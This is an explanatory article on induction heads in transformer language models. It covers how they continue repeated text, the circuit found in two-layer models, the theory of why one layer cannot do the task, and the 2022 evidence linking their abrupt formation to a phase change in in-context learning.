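# Induction heads and the in-context learning phase change: how far a mechanistic prediction held

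## In-context learning, attention heads and training loss

An induction head is a small component of a language model that continues repeated text. When the current word has appeared earlier, the head finds that occurrence and raises the probability of the word that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported that these heads form abruptly, early in training, at the same time as models become much better at using the text they are given. The authors, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, argued that induction heads might account for most of that ability in models of any size, though they described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

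The claim drew attention because the change was visible without examining the model's internals. It appeared as a bump in the training loss, a measure of prediction error that engineers track and that normally falls along a steadily flattening curve. The paper linked the bump to a circuit, a few connected parts of the network whose joint computation Olsson and colleagues could describe. They called the episode a phase change, by loose analogy with melting ice, and knew of no earlier phase change in machine learning that anyone had explained mechanistically.

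### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on large amounts of text adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

The loss at one position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that assigned them equal probability would have a loss of 10.82 nats per token. Subtracting losses corresponds to dividing probabilities,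 so a difference in nats can be converted into a ratio of probabilities.

After an initial transient, the loss averaged over many positions is regular enough that Kaplan and colleagues could fit it with simple power laws in model size and training steps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) followed the losses of individual tokens through more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that each token's improvement is concentrated in a short stretch of training. These stretches fall at different times, so the sum of the losses looks smooth. On this account, sudden learning is ordinary for single tokens, but we need to explain why so many predictions would shift together that the average shows it. Olsson and colleagues noted that even the arrival of arithmetic, which many people find striking, would be microscopic on the loss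 curve. They found that the curve was convex, meaning that its descent kept flattening, everywhere except at the loss bump.

### What an attention head does

The models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has an attention part and a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, so every position carries a running sum of the layers' outputs so far. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream, and much of their vocabulary for it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer,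 a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The MLP treats each position separately. Attention is therefore the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another, and it does so through several heads working in parallel: eight per layer in the base translation model of Vaswani and colleagues, twelve in the small models of the 2022 study. Each head has its own learned matrices, with which it computes three vectors at every position from the residual stream there: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position i should draw on position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j and divides by the square root of d, the length of those vectors. Softmax turns the results into weights, and the head sums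 the values with those weights:

α(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

output(i) = Σⱼ α(i, j) vⱼ

A mask sets the weights of all positions after i to zero, since otherwise the model could read the token it has to predict. The head then multiplies its output by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

The table of weights α is the head's attention pattern. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values and output matrix determine what it writes once it attends there. Because these two parts have separate parameters, a researcher can study or disturb one while holding the other fixed. Most of the measurements below rely on this.

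Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer models out of their fit of loss against computing power because going from one layer to two caused a noticeable lump in the data. Olsson and colleagues later thought it quite plausible that the lump has to do with induction heads, which did not form in their standard one-layer models.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is any improvement in a model's predictions that comes from text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Researchers measure it in two ways that are easy to confuse.

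The better known measure is few-shot accuracy. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested it by placing solved examples of a task in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into a window of 2,048 tokens, and scored many of the tasks by the share of questions the model got right. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction and no examples, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% in the few-shot setting, so the examples added about seven points. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognizes one from its training.

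The other measure is the loss at each position in the context, which requires no tasks. Kaplan and colleagues recorded it over 1,024-token contexts and found that it falls as a power law with position, so the model predicts better the more text it has seen. Part of this decline comes from text itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the uncertainty of the next token cannot rise as the number of known preceding tokens grows. The shape of the decline also depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found a power law plus a constant for language and for video frames, while in images the loss was largest for the first pixels and near the centre. A model still has to learn to use the context, and Kaplan and colleagues found that their models learned short-range information first and longer-range correlations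 later. It was therefore unsurprising in 2022 that predictions of late tokens improved more than those of early ones during training, but the speed of the change was a surprise.

Olsson and colleagues chose the second measure, loss by position. They regarded it as the macro view and few-shot accuracy as the micro view, and preferred it because it is more general and does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks. They acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. They also assumed that the two measures are correlated on average, which later work on few-shot tasks gave reason to doubt.

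The 2022 paper measures each model's in-context learning with one number, which compares the loss at two positions. The token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token of a context minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. A higher value means more use of context. The paper's formal definition reverses the sign and calls the result the "in-context learning score". The paper acknowledges that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token a reader can usually tell the language and the type of document, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token samples. The paper also reports that other positions led to the same conclusions.

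If a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4 nats. The correct token then receives about e^0.4 = 1.49 times as much probability at the later position, roughly 7.4% instead of 5.0%. These probabilities are geometric means, because the loss averages logarithms, so a typical token need not gain by that factor. The same 0.4 could come from a minority of tokens, such as repeated names, that go from very unlikely to nearly certain while the others hardly change. In the 2022 study, the difference was less than 0.15 nats before the phase change, a probability ratio of at most 1.16, and about 0.4 nats after it.

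The difference between the two losses stays the same if a model improves equally at both positions. It can also rise because prediction at the 50th token got worse.

### Induction heads as a pattern of behaviour

Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLPs, where they could work out from the weights what the heads computed. That kind of analysis is far harder in large models with MLPs. The 2022 study therefore defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Random tokens have no grammar or familiar phrases, so knowing English doesn't help a model predict them, but from the second copy onwards it can predict every token by looking up what followed the current token last time.

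Suppose the sequence contains token A followed by token B, and the model has now reached A again. By definition, an induction head attends to the earlier B (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because this rule works for any A and B, a head that follows it cannot rely on a memorized table of common word pairs.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give an explicit formula for the first part. For a random sequence of n tokens shown twice, the prefix-matching score of a head is

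(1/n) · Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n.

At position i in the second copy, the previous occurrence of the same token is at i − n, and the token after it is at i − n + 1. The score is the average attention paid to position i − n + 1, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Aoyama and colleagues used n = 50, for which a head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions would score about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues instead repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over ten such sequences. Real heads fall along a continuum, with no natural threshold for counting as an induction head, but some score far above chance.

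The copying score takes what the head adds to the residual stream and passes it straight through the unembedding, skipping any later layers. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the average logit, kept only the increases, and calculated what share of the total increase, across the tokens in the sample, went to the attended token. They then rescaled that share to run from −1 to 1. Aoyama and colleagues compute a similar measure, which they call logit attribution, and note that it misses whatever the head contributes through later layers. For example, one head in Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process its output further.

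Both scores measure single heads. To test the whole model, Aoyama and colleagues used associative recall, which measures how often the model ranks B first after seeing A, B and later A again. In the training run they show in detail, this accuracy rose slightly later than the head scores did. The metric may explain the delay, since B can rise from last to second among 50,257 candidates without changing the accuracy.

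This definition does not specify how a head works inside. In the cases Elhage and colleagues analysed, an induction head depended on an earlier head that copies information about each token into the next position. A head with quite different internals would still qualify if it behaved the same way, and Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2. The definition also leaves out in-context learning in the broad sense, which is a strength because it allows the paper's main claim to be wrong. A head can pass the test on random tokens and still contribute little to in-context learning on ordinary text.

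### Removing a head

Researchers can test directly what a head contributes by ablating it, which means removing it from the trained model and measuring what gets worse. In a zero ablation, which Olsson and colleagues call a full ablation, the researcher replaces the head's output with zeros and lets everything downstream recompute. A mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many texts, so later layers receive a typical output instead of zeros. A pattern-preserving ablation runs the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern in the intact model, and the second zeroes the head's output while forcing all the other heads to keep their recorded patterns.

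The choice of ablation affects which heads appear necessary. An earlier head that gives an induction head the information it needs for matching contributes by changing where the induction head attends. Zero-ablating the earlier head should therefore disrupt the matching, but a pattern-preserving ablation leaves the matching intact and can make the earlier head look unnecessary. Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation for their main results. This method is suited to measuring what each head itself writes into the residual stream, but it is a poor guide to which heads the circuit needs.

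## 2021: How two attention heads continue a repeated sequence

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit behind induction heads in models far too small to be useful. They trained transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, typically with twelve attention heads per layer and a context of 2,048 tokens. When the attention patterns are held fixed, such a model is linear apart from a rescaling of its vectors. Every path from an input token to an output logit is then a product of weight matrices, which they could multiply out and inspect.

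One-layer models already copy. A head in such a model can connect an earlier token, the current token and a candidate for the next one, a pattern the paper calls a skip-trigram. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head might raise the probability of "mind". In one model, ten of the twelve heads did a significant amount of copying, meaning they raised the probability of an earlier token where the training data made it a plausible successor to the current one. This is a crude form of in-context learning because it doesn't depend on what followed the current token earlier in the same text. It also produces predictable errors, because the current token helps determine where a head attends but doesn't affect what the head writes, which depends only on the earlier token. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote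 "keep … in bay".

A second layer adds a new kind of computation only if its heads use the output of the first layer's heads. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The earlier head's output can enter the later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves from the positions it attends to.

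The authors measured how strongly each second-layer head's input matrices overlapped with each first-layer head's output. Their figure for the two-layer model they analyzed showed one pronounced connection, K-composition between a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. They later found a programming error behind the figure. The corrected version keeps that connection but shows more composition, and two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Some heads in that model therefore do more than the minimal two-head circuit describes. Removing all V-composition at once, with the attention patterns frozen, had little effect on the loss.

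### One sequence, position by position

The words in the four-token sequence "blue fork rain blue" are unrelated, so the only basis for predicting the next token is that "fork" followed "blue" the first time.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Does the key match the query "blue"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | fork | "preceded by blue" | yes |
| 3 | rain | "preceded by fork" | no |
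| 4 | blue | "preceded by rain" | no |

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the token before it and adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream at the current position. The residual stream at position 2 now encodes both the current token, "fork", and the previous token, "blue". The two remain separate because the head writes into different directions of the vector from those that hold the current token.

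The induction head sits in the second layer. Its query at position 4 encodes the current token, "blue". Its keys encode what the previous-token head added, so the key at position 2 encodes "blue", although the token there is "fork". This key matches the query, so the head attends to position 2. Position 1 contains "blue", but its key does not match because no "blue" came before it.

The value path then uses the other piece of information at position 2, the token "fork", and the head's output raises the logit of "fork". The attended token determines what the head writes, although it plays no part in the matching. If the text continues with "fork", the query at position 5 matches the key at position 3, and the head raises the logit of "rain". Two heads can continue a repeated passage of any length in this way, one token at a time.

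When the current token had not occurred before, no key matched, and the induction heads in the 2021 model attended to a special token at the start of the text. Heads often attend to a token like this, whose value vector is small, so they add little to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the pattern in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where names such as "Dursley" consist of several tokens that recur together. If the heads really match the current token to an earlier copy and attend to the token after it, they should do the same on random tokens. The researchers tested this on a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads attended where the hypothesis predicted. The prediction was modest, because it concerned heads they had already identified in a model they had already trained.

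### The weights behind the match

The same account can be checked in the parameters. Write xᵢ for the vector of the token at position i before any attention, and P for the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. If that head attends only to the previous token, the residual stream at position j after the first layer contains xⱼ + P xⱼ₋₁. The induction head multiplies the residual stream by its query matrix W_Q and its key matrix W_K. The part of its attention score that performs induction, leaving out the division by √d, is

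score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P xⱼ₋₁

This query-key term compares the current token with the token before position j. Multiplying in the embedding matrix on both sides turns the middle of the expression into a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row a and column b is how much a current token a raises the score of positions right after token b. Induction requires large entries where a and b are the same token.

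A second table, the output-value matrix W_U W_O W_V W_E, describes the induction head's output. It applies the embedding (W_E), then the head's value and output matrices (W_V and W_O), then the unembedding (W_U). Each entry gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends to a particular token. A head that copies should have large positive entries on this diagonal too.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues as a summary. An eigenvector of the output-value matrix is a mixture of tokens that the matrix turns into a multiple of the same mixture, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of those same tokens. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, whereas a copying matrix should have mostly positive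 ones. The calculation takes little compute because the large matrix is a product of thin ones and has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a 64-by-64 matrix, where 64 is the length of the head's value vectors.

All the induction heads in the two-layer model scored near the positive extreme on both tables. The authors noted that this might be circular, since they had chosen the heads partly for their strong K-composition. They answered that a strong connection need not be positive, and that nothing in the selection favoured positive output-value matrices. Olsson and colleagues later found that scores computed from the weights agree well with the behavioural scores for copying and prefix matching in small attention-only models.

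A head whose matrix has positive eigenvalues may still fail to copy some tokens. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal, so a positive total means only that tokens raise their own logits on average. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged such cases and kept the test because it agreed with their inspection of the weights.

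### How large the match must be

A match at the right position is not enough, because softmax divides the attention among all positions. Suppose there are 100 of them, 99 with a score of 0 and the right one with a score of s. The right one then receives

e^s / (e^s + 99)

of the attention. With s = 0 this is 1%. An advantage of 2 gives about 7%, an advantage of 4 about 36% and an advantage of 8 about 97%.

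The query-key term is a product, so its size depends on both heads. Halving the strength of either the previous-token head's output or the induction head's matching halves s. If s starts at 8, halving one cuts the attention on the right token by more than half, from 97% to 36%, and halving both cuts it to 7%.

Longer contexts require a larger score advantage. Among 2,048 positions, a position with an advantage of 8 gets only 59% of the attention, and it needs an advantage of about 11 to get back to 97%. The required advantage grows with the logarithm of the context length, which is slow enough for one head to handle long texts.

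### Why one layer is not enough

In a standard one-layer model, the key at each position depends only on the token there and perhaps its place in the sequence, so it contains no information about the neighbouring token. Adding heads to the layer does not help, because they run in parallel and none receives another's output.

Without positional information, a single attention layer cannot tell which token followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. "Blue fork rain blue" and "blue rain fork blue" contain the same tokens and end with the same word, so the layer makes the same prediction for both, although the correct next words are "fork" and "rain" respectively. With positional information, the layer can distinguish the two sequences, but the head must still score each position without regard to what precedes it.

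The obstacle disappears if something else puts the previous token into the key. The smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues built for an experiment in 2022 do this, and so can the short convolutions in some later architectures. The two steps must still happen in order. *1 layer induction heads and some research*, an informal forum experiment, illustrates this with small models trained on repeating blocks of 16 to 48 random tokens. Two parallel heads in one layer learned a rough positional shortcut, and their induction score levelled off at about 0.06. When the second head instead received the first head's output, an induction head formed. The author calls this arrangement a single layer but concedes that readers may name it differently.

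Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that can solve the task, even with positional information. In their version of the task, the model must output, for every token, whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence. If a one-layer transformer does this for all sequences of n tokens, the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n.

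The proof uses the transformer to solve a communication game. Alice holds a string of k bits, and Bob holds a number that picks out one of them. Alice can send Bob only one message, and he must then give the value of that bit. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must be at least k bits long.

Alice and Bob now build a sequence together. Before each of Alice's bits, Bob places a marker, using a question mark for the bit he wants and a zero for the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct continuation is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

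In one layer, each position adds a term to the weighted sum at the end, regardless of its neighbors. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her positions without knowing Bob's markers. For each head, she sends Bob one averaged vector and one number for its total weight. This takes a number of bits proportional to mp, or to hmp for all the heads. Bob adds his terms and gets the answer. If hmp were much smaller than k, Alice would have sent fewer bits than the game requires. The argument fails with a second layer, because after the first layer the vectors at Alice's positions already depend on Bob's markers.

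A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of n. When n doubles, the two-layer model needs only a constant number of extra bits, while the minimum size of a one-layer model doubles. Sanford and colleagues therefore call the one-layer requirement exponentially larger.

The theorem is weaker as an explanation of actual language models. A one-layer model with 12 heads and an embedding dimension of 768, the typical sizes in the 2021 paper, has an hmp of 147,456 at 16 bits of precision. That is 72 times its context of 2,048 tokens, so a bound proportional to n does not rule out induction in such a model. The evidence that such a model fails to learn induction is empirical. Sanford and colleagues cite similar evidence from Bietti and colleagues (2023), who trained two-layer transformers on a synthetic version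 of the task but found one-layer ones difficult to train. The proof also depends on finite precision. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) describes a newer technique for proving limits on one-layer transformers even with infinite precision.

### What two layers can represent

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one attention head each, and no MLPs, are enough for the basic task. The construction splits the work between the layers much as the trained models do. The first layer needs only relative position, like a previous-token head, and the second needs only the similarity between tokens.

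Real induction heads sometimes match more than one token, and theorists disagreed about how many layers and heads this requires. The usual test case is a Markov chain of order k, a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next token depend on the last k tokens. A good predictor finds every earlier occurrence of the last k tokens and counts what came next. Earlier constructions used either two layers, with more heads as k grew, or three layers with one head each. Ekbote and colleagues (2025) showed in *What One Cannot, Two Can* that two layers with one head each suffice for any k.

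The first head in this construction attends to the k preceding positions with weights in the ratio 3, 9, 27 and so on, from nearest to farthest. For k = 3, the weights are 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. The resulting mixture identifies the three tokens and their order. The second layer must compare it with a mixture of the current token and the two before it. Older constructions used an additional head or layer to produce this second mixture.

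Ekbote and colleagues get it from the MLP between the layers. The most distant token has more weight than all the others combined, so the MLP can isolate it, subtract it and add the current token in its place. The second head then attends most strongly where the two mixtures point in the same direction, which happens only at exact matches.

This construction shows what two layers can represent, but much less about what training finds. The paper's training result covers only chains of order 1, in a simplified model where the optimizer adjusts the first layer's positional weights, then a single number in the second layer, and everything else is set in advance. But in an experiment with chains of order 3, the trained first layer's attention rose over the three preceding positions and vanished beyond them, as in the construction.

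### A second route in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues reported signs of a different induction circuit in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. This circuit connects its two heads through the query instead of the key, and uses token positions to find the token to attend to.

In "blue fork rain blue", the earlier head attends from position 4 to position 1 because both hold "blue". It copies that token's position, not the token itself, into the residual stream at position 4. The later head's query matrix shifts this position forward by one, from 1 to 2. The query then matches the key at position 2, and the head copies "fork". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head supplies information for the later head's query. The circuit doesn't need a previous-token head.

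If the model encodes positions as sine and cosine waves, one fixed matrix can advance every position by one step. Each pair of numbers in the encoding of position p has the form (sin ωp, cos ωp), and rotating that pair through the angle ω gives the pair for p + 1.

The circuit works only if the residual stream contains positional information. GPT-2 adds this information there, but the models Anthropic studied add it just before computing queries and keys, which keeps it out of the residual stream. Rotary encoding, a widely used alternative, also keeps it out. The prefix-matching score does not distinguish the two circuits.

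Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar data develop the same internal features and circuits. Olsson and colleagues suggested that their analysis of the weights extends universality from attention patterns to the circuits that produce them. Their remark about GPT-2 counts against this, because a different way of encoding position seems to have been enough to produce a different circuit. But they gave no measurements for that circuit and did not say how much of GPT-2's induction depends on it.

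### Two replications

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment on the 2022 paper and published two replications with it. Both replications examine the heads in trained models, not how the heads form during training.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer attention-only transformers, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. He tested the explanation by substitution. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version written by hand, and compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from ablating the head. The share recovered is

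1 − (loss with substitute − original loss) / (loss with head ablated − original loss)

A perfect description recovers 100%, and one no better than removing the head recovers nothing.

For the previous-token head, a rule that attended only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attended to the first token and to exact matches of the current token recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two successive tokens, so that an earlier "A B C" leads from "A B" to "C", recovered another 10%.

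The textbook description therefore does not explain about 35% of the induction head's effect, even in a two-layer model without MLPs. Including longer matches still leaves about a quarter unexplained. The gain from longer matches fits the corrected figure of Elhage and colleagues, in which some induction heads use several preceding tokens. Scherlis also noticed that the head's output-value matrix did some fuzzy matching between tokens of similar meaning. His substitution changed only the attention scores, so it tested where the heads attend but not what they copy.

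In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues said that large models form many induction heads, and that the basic building block of these heads is K-composition with a previous-token head. Three months later, Olsson and colleagues wrote that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, and that the earlier paper had worked through only one head in a small attention-only model.

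Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural criterion to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a family of openly released models. He found candidates in both, mostly from the middle layers onwards. In the largest GPT-2 and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, he singled out heads for which virtually every token in a repeated Harry Potter paragraph attended to the token that had followed it the first time. Repeated English is a less strict test than the random tokens in the formal definition. The result shows that the behaviour exists in models that Anthropic did not train, but not which circuit produces it, and in GPT-2 at least two were possible.

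## 2022: The abrupt change seen in 34 language models

Elhage and colleagues found their circuit in models that had finished training, so their work did not show when in training such heads appear. The 2022 study began when Chris Olah, one of its authors, noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model during training. He had the idea of checking which tokens' losses changed most across the bump, and he made the connection to in-context learning. Nobody had predicted the bump from the circuit, so this explanation came after the fact. Its first real test was whether the bump, the heads and the better use of context would also appear together in other models.

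### The models and their snapshots

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 decoder-only transformers. They trained twelve small models for the study, one with and one without MLPs at each depth from one to six layers, on about 10 billion tokens each. Six "full-scale" models, which Anthropic also used for other projects, ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The rest were small models with different training data or a modified architecture, and controls for that modification. The training text was mostly filtered web pages and internet books, with about 10% Python code.

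The researchers saved 200 snapshots (copies of the weights) of each small model, one every 50 training steps, or roughly 50 million tokens. They had only 14 or 15 for each full-scale model, because the interval between snapshots doubled each time. They ran every snapshot on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and recorded the loss on each token. They scored the attention heads separately, on repeated random tokens. They trained each model only once, so the study doesn't measure how much the timing varies between runs of the same model.

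### What changed, and when

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window and then stayed there for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues put this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. For the small models, they give a different range of approximately 1 to 3 billion tokens, which is 10–30% of their much shorter runs. They do not reconcile the two ranges, which overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion tokens. Their claim is best read as applying to each model separately, with the different measurements changing together at whatever token count the change occurs.

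The rise does not depend on the choice of positions 50 and 500. The researchers also plotted how fast the loss falls with the logarithm of the position, at every point in training. Before the window, the loss largely stopped falling after about the 50th token, but after the window it kept falling at later tokens. If a difference of 0.4 nats between positions 50 and 500 is spread evenly over the logarithm of the position, the loss falls by 0.12 nats each time the context doubles. The same calculation gives at most 0.045 nats before the window.

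The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly in the same window. These heads were in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the network in the 24- and 40-layer models. The score does not measure copying. In the models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, so they lowered the probability of the token they attended to. The researchers listed these heads among their unexplained observations.

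The loss bump also fell in this window. A bump need only be a stretch where the loss falls faster for a while and then slows again. The claim that the curve is convex everywhere else is slightly too strong. The small models' curves also deviate a little at about 5 billion tokens, where the researchers reduced weight decay (a pressure that keeps weights small), and the six-layer model with MLPs had a loss spike that they could not explain. The loss curves of the deeper small models seem to have followed the one-layer model's curve until the bump, so additional layers had made little visible difference to the average loss before then.

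The average loss doesn't show which tokens are improving. To track them, the researchers took one token from each of the 10,000 texts and recorded its loss at every snapshot, so each snapshot became a list of 10,000 numbers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists differ most, and plotted each model's training as a path along the first two directions. The path would be straight if the same tokens kept improving in the same proportions. In the models with more than one layer, it turned sharply during the window, so a different set of predictions had begun to change. Two directions can't capture every change in 10,000 losses, but this turn was the main departure from the earlier course of training.

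In one-layer models, the token-loss difference never grew much, no induction heads formed, the loss had no bump and the path had no sharp turn. Elhage and colleagues had already found no induction heads in one-layer models, so that result was expected, but the absence of the other three changes was new evidence.

The listed observations are not all independent. The token-loss difference, the bump and the turn all summarize losses on the same 10,000 texts, so a large enough change in those losses would probably show up in all three. Only the prefix-matching score comes from a separate test. This leaves one coincidence to explain, which is that predictions on ordinary text changed around the time induction heads appeared. The researchers also used the slope of the token-loss difference to mark the window on their plots, then looked for the other changes inside it.

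### Which tokens improve and which get worse

Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window. Most of the changes were at tokens that occur several times. For example, the phrase "The Dursleys" appears repeatedly and consists of four tokens, the last of which is "leys". At one occurrence, the loss on "leys" dropped dramatically because the model could now continue the name from an earlier mention.

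Other predictions got worse. The paragraph mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. After the phase change, the model predicted that "Mrs" would be followed by "D", the first token of "Dursley", and gave "Potter" a lower probability than before. An induction head would cause this error by raising the logit of "D", which lowers the probability of every other token because probabilities must sum to one.

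The size of the gain and the loss follows from the softmax function. Suppose a head adds b to the logit of a token whose probability was q. The new probability is

q e^b / Z, where Z = 1 − q + q e^b

and the probability of every other token is divided by Z. If "D" had a probability of 10% and the head adds 3 to its logit, then Z is about 2.91 and the new probability is 69%. When the text does repeat, the loss at this position falls by 3 − ln Z, or 1.93 nats. When it doesn't, the loss rises by ln Z, or 1.07 nats, whichever other token comes next. Copying lowers the average loss as long as the text repeats in more than 36% of such cases. A model can therefore make a new kind of mistake and still be better overall.

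This also explains how such changes can become visible in an average over all tokens. If copying lowered the loss by 1.93 nats on 8% of tokens and raised it by 1.07 nats on another 4%, the average loss would fall by 0.11 nats. A skill that matters for one token in 100,000 would lower the average by only 0.00002 nats, even if it lowered the loss by 2 nats each time. Timing also affects whether a change is visible. The improvements Wang followed were scattered over training and blended into a smooth curve. But an induction head works for any pair of tokens, so once it forms, predictions of repeated names, phrases and variable names in code can all improve at once. They improve more at late positions, which have more earlier text to match, and this raises the token-loss difference.

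The researchers acknowledged that a single paragraph is anecdotal evidence. The errors in it are still better evidence than the improvements. Almost any way of using context would help with repeated names, whereas predicting "Dursley" after every "Mrs" suggests a mechanism that looks up earlier uses of the current token and copies what came next. The paper relies on ablations for systematic evidence that the heads cause these changes.

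### Why the difference is the same at every size

After the phase change, loss on the 500th token was about 0.4 nats lower than on the 50th in nearly every model. This token-loss difference hardly changed with further training, and it was about the same in a small two-layer model with 24 attention heads as in the 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model with 1,600. One would normally expect a larger model, or one trained for longer, to make better use of its context. Olsson and colleagues listed the near-constant difference among their unexplained findings.

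They first checked whether their choice of positions was responsible. For the full-scale models, they used the last token of the 8,192-token context instead of the 500th and compared it with various earlier positions. The differences between models remained small, and with some of those positions the smaller models did slightly better.

This is partly because large models gain their advantage very early in the context. They predict better than small models at every position, but most of the gap opens within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by a similar amount in both. The researchers suggested that large models already contain much of the information that small ones have to get from the text. Around the 100th token, small models improved slightly more per token than large ones, perhaps because they were picking up information that the large models had extracted much earlier.

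Equal differences in loss don't necessarily reflect equal ability. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.5 to 3.1 nats between the two positions, and a large model's from 2.5 to 2.1. Both raise the probability of the correct token by a factor of 1.49, but the large model starts from 8.2% and the small one from 3.0%. The large model has already made the easy gains, such as learning which words commonly follow each other, so its 0.4-nat improvement probably takes more sophisticated predictions.

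That account does not explain why greater ability and greater difficulty should cancel so exactly, as the researchers acknowledged. In a footnote, they also considered that the information gained from context might overlap little with what a model learns by other means, in which case these gains would not become harder as the model improves.

The constant difference of 0.4 nats between loss at the 50th and 500th tokens weakens the argument that induction heads account for most in-context learning in a fully trained model. Loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so loss at the 500th must fall just as much to keep the difference constant. New mechanisms could cause that fall without changing the difference. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues considered the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. The difference is also the same for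 a tiny model and a 13-billion-parameter one, so it leaves out much of what makes large models useful. This problem became important in later work on few-shot accuracy.

### Other explanations for the coincidence

The argument for a causal link is that two abrupt changes are unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance. Something must connect them, and the simplest connection is that induction heads produce the improvement. Olsson and colleagues added that over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms in the window. That figure requires the difference to start at 0.1 nats or less; at their stated upper limit of 0.15, it would be about 63%. Both percentages measure how much of the difference appears at the same time as the heads, which could be more or less than what the heads contribute. The researchers rated this evidence as medium and correlational for both small and large models.

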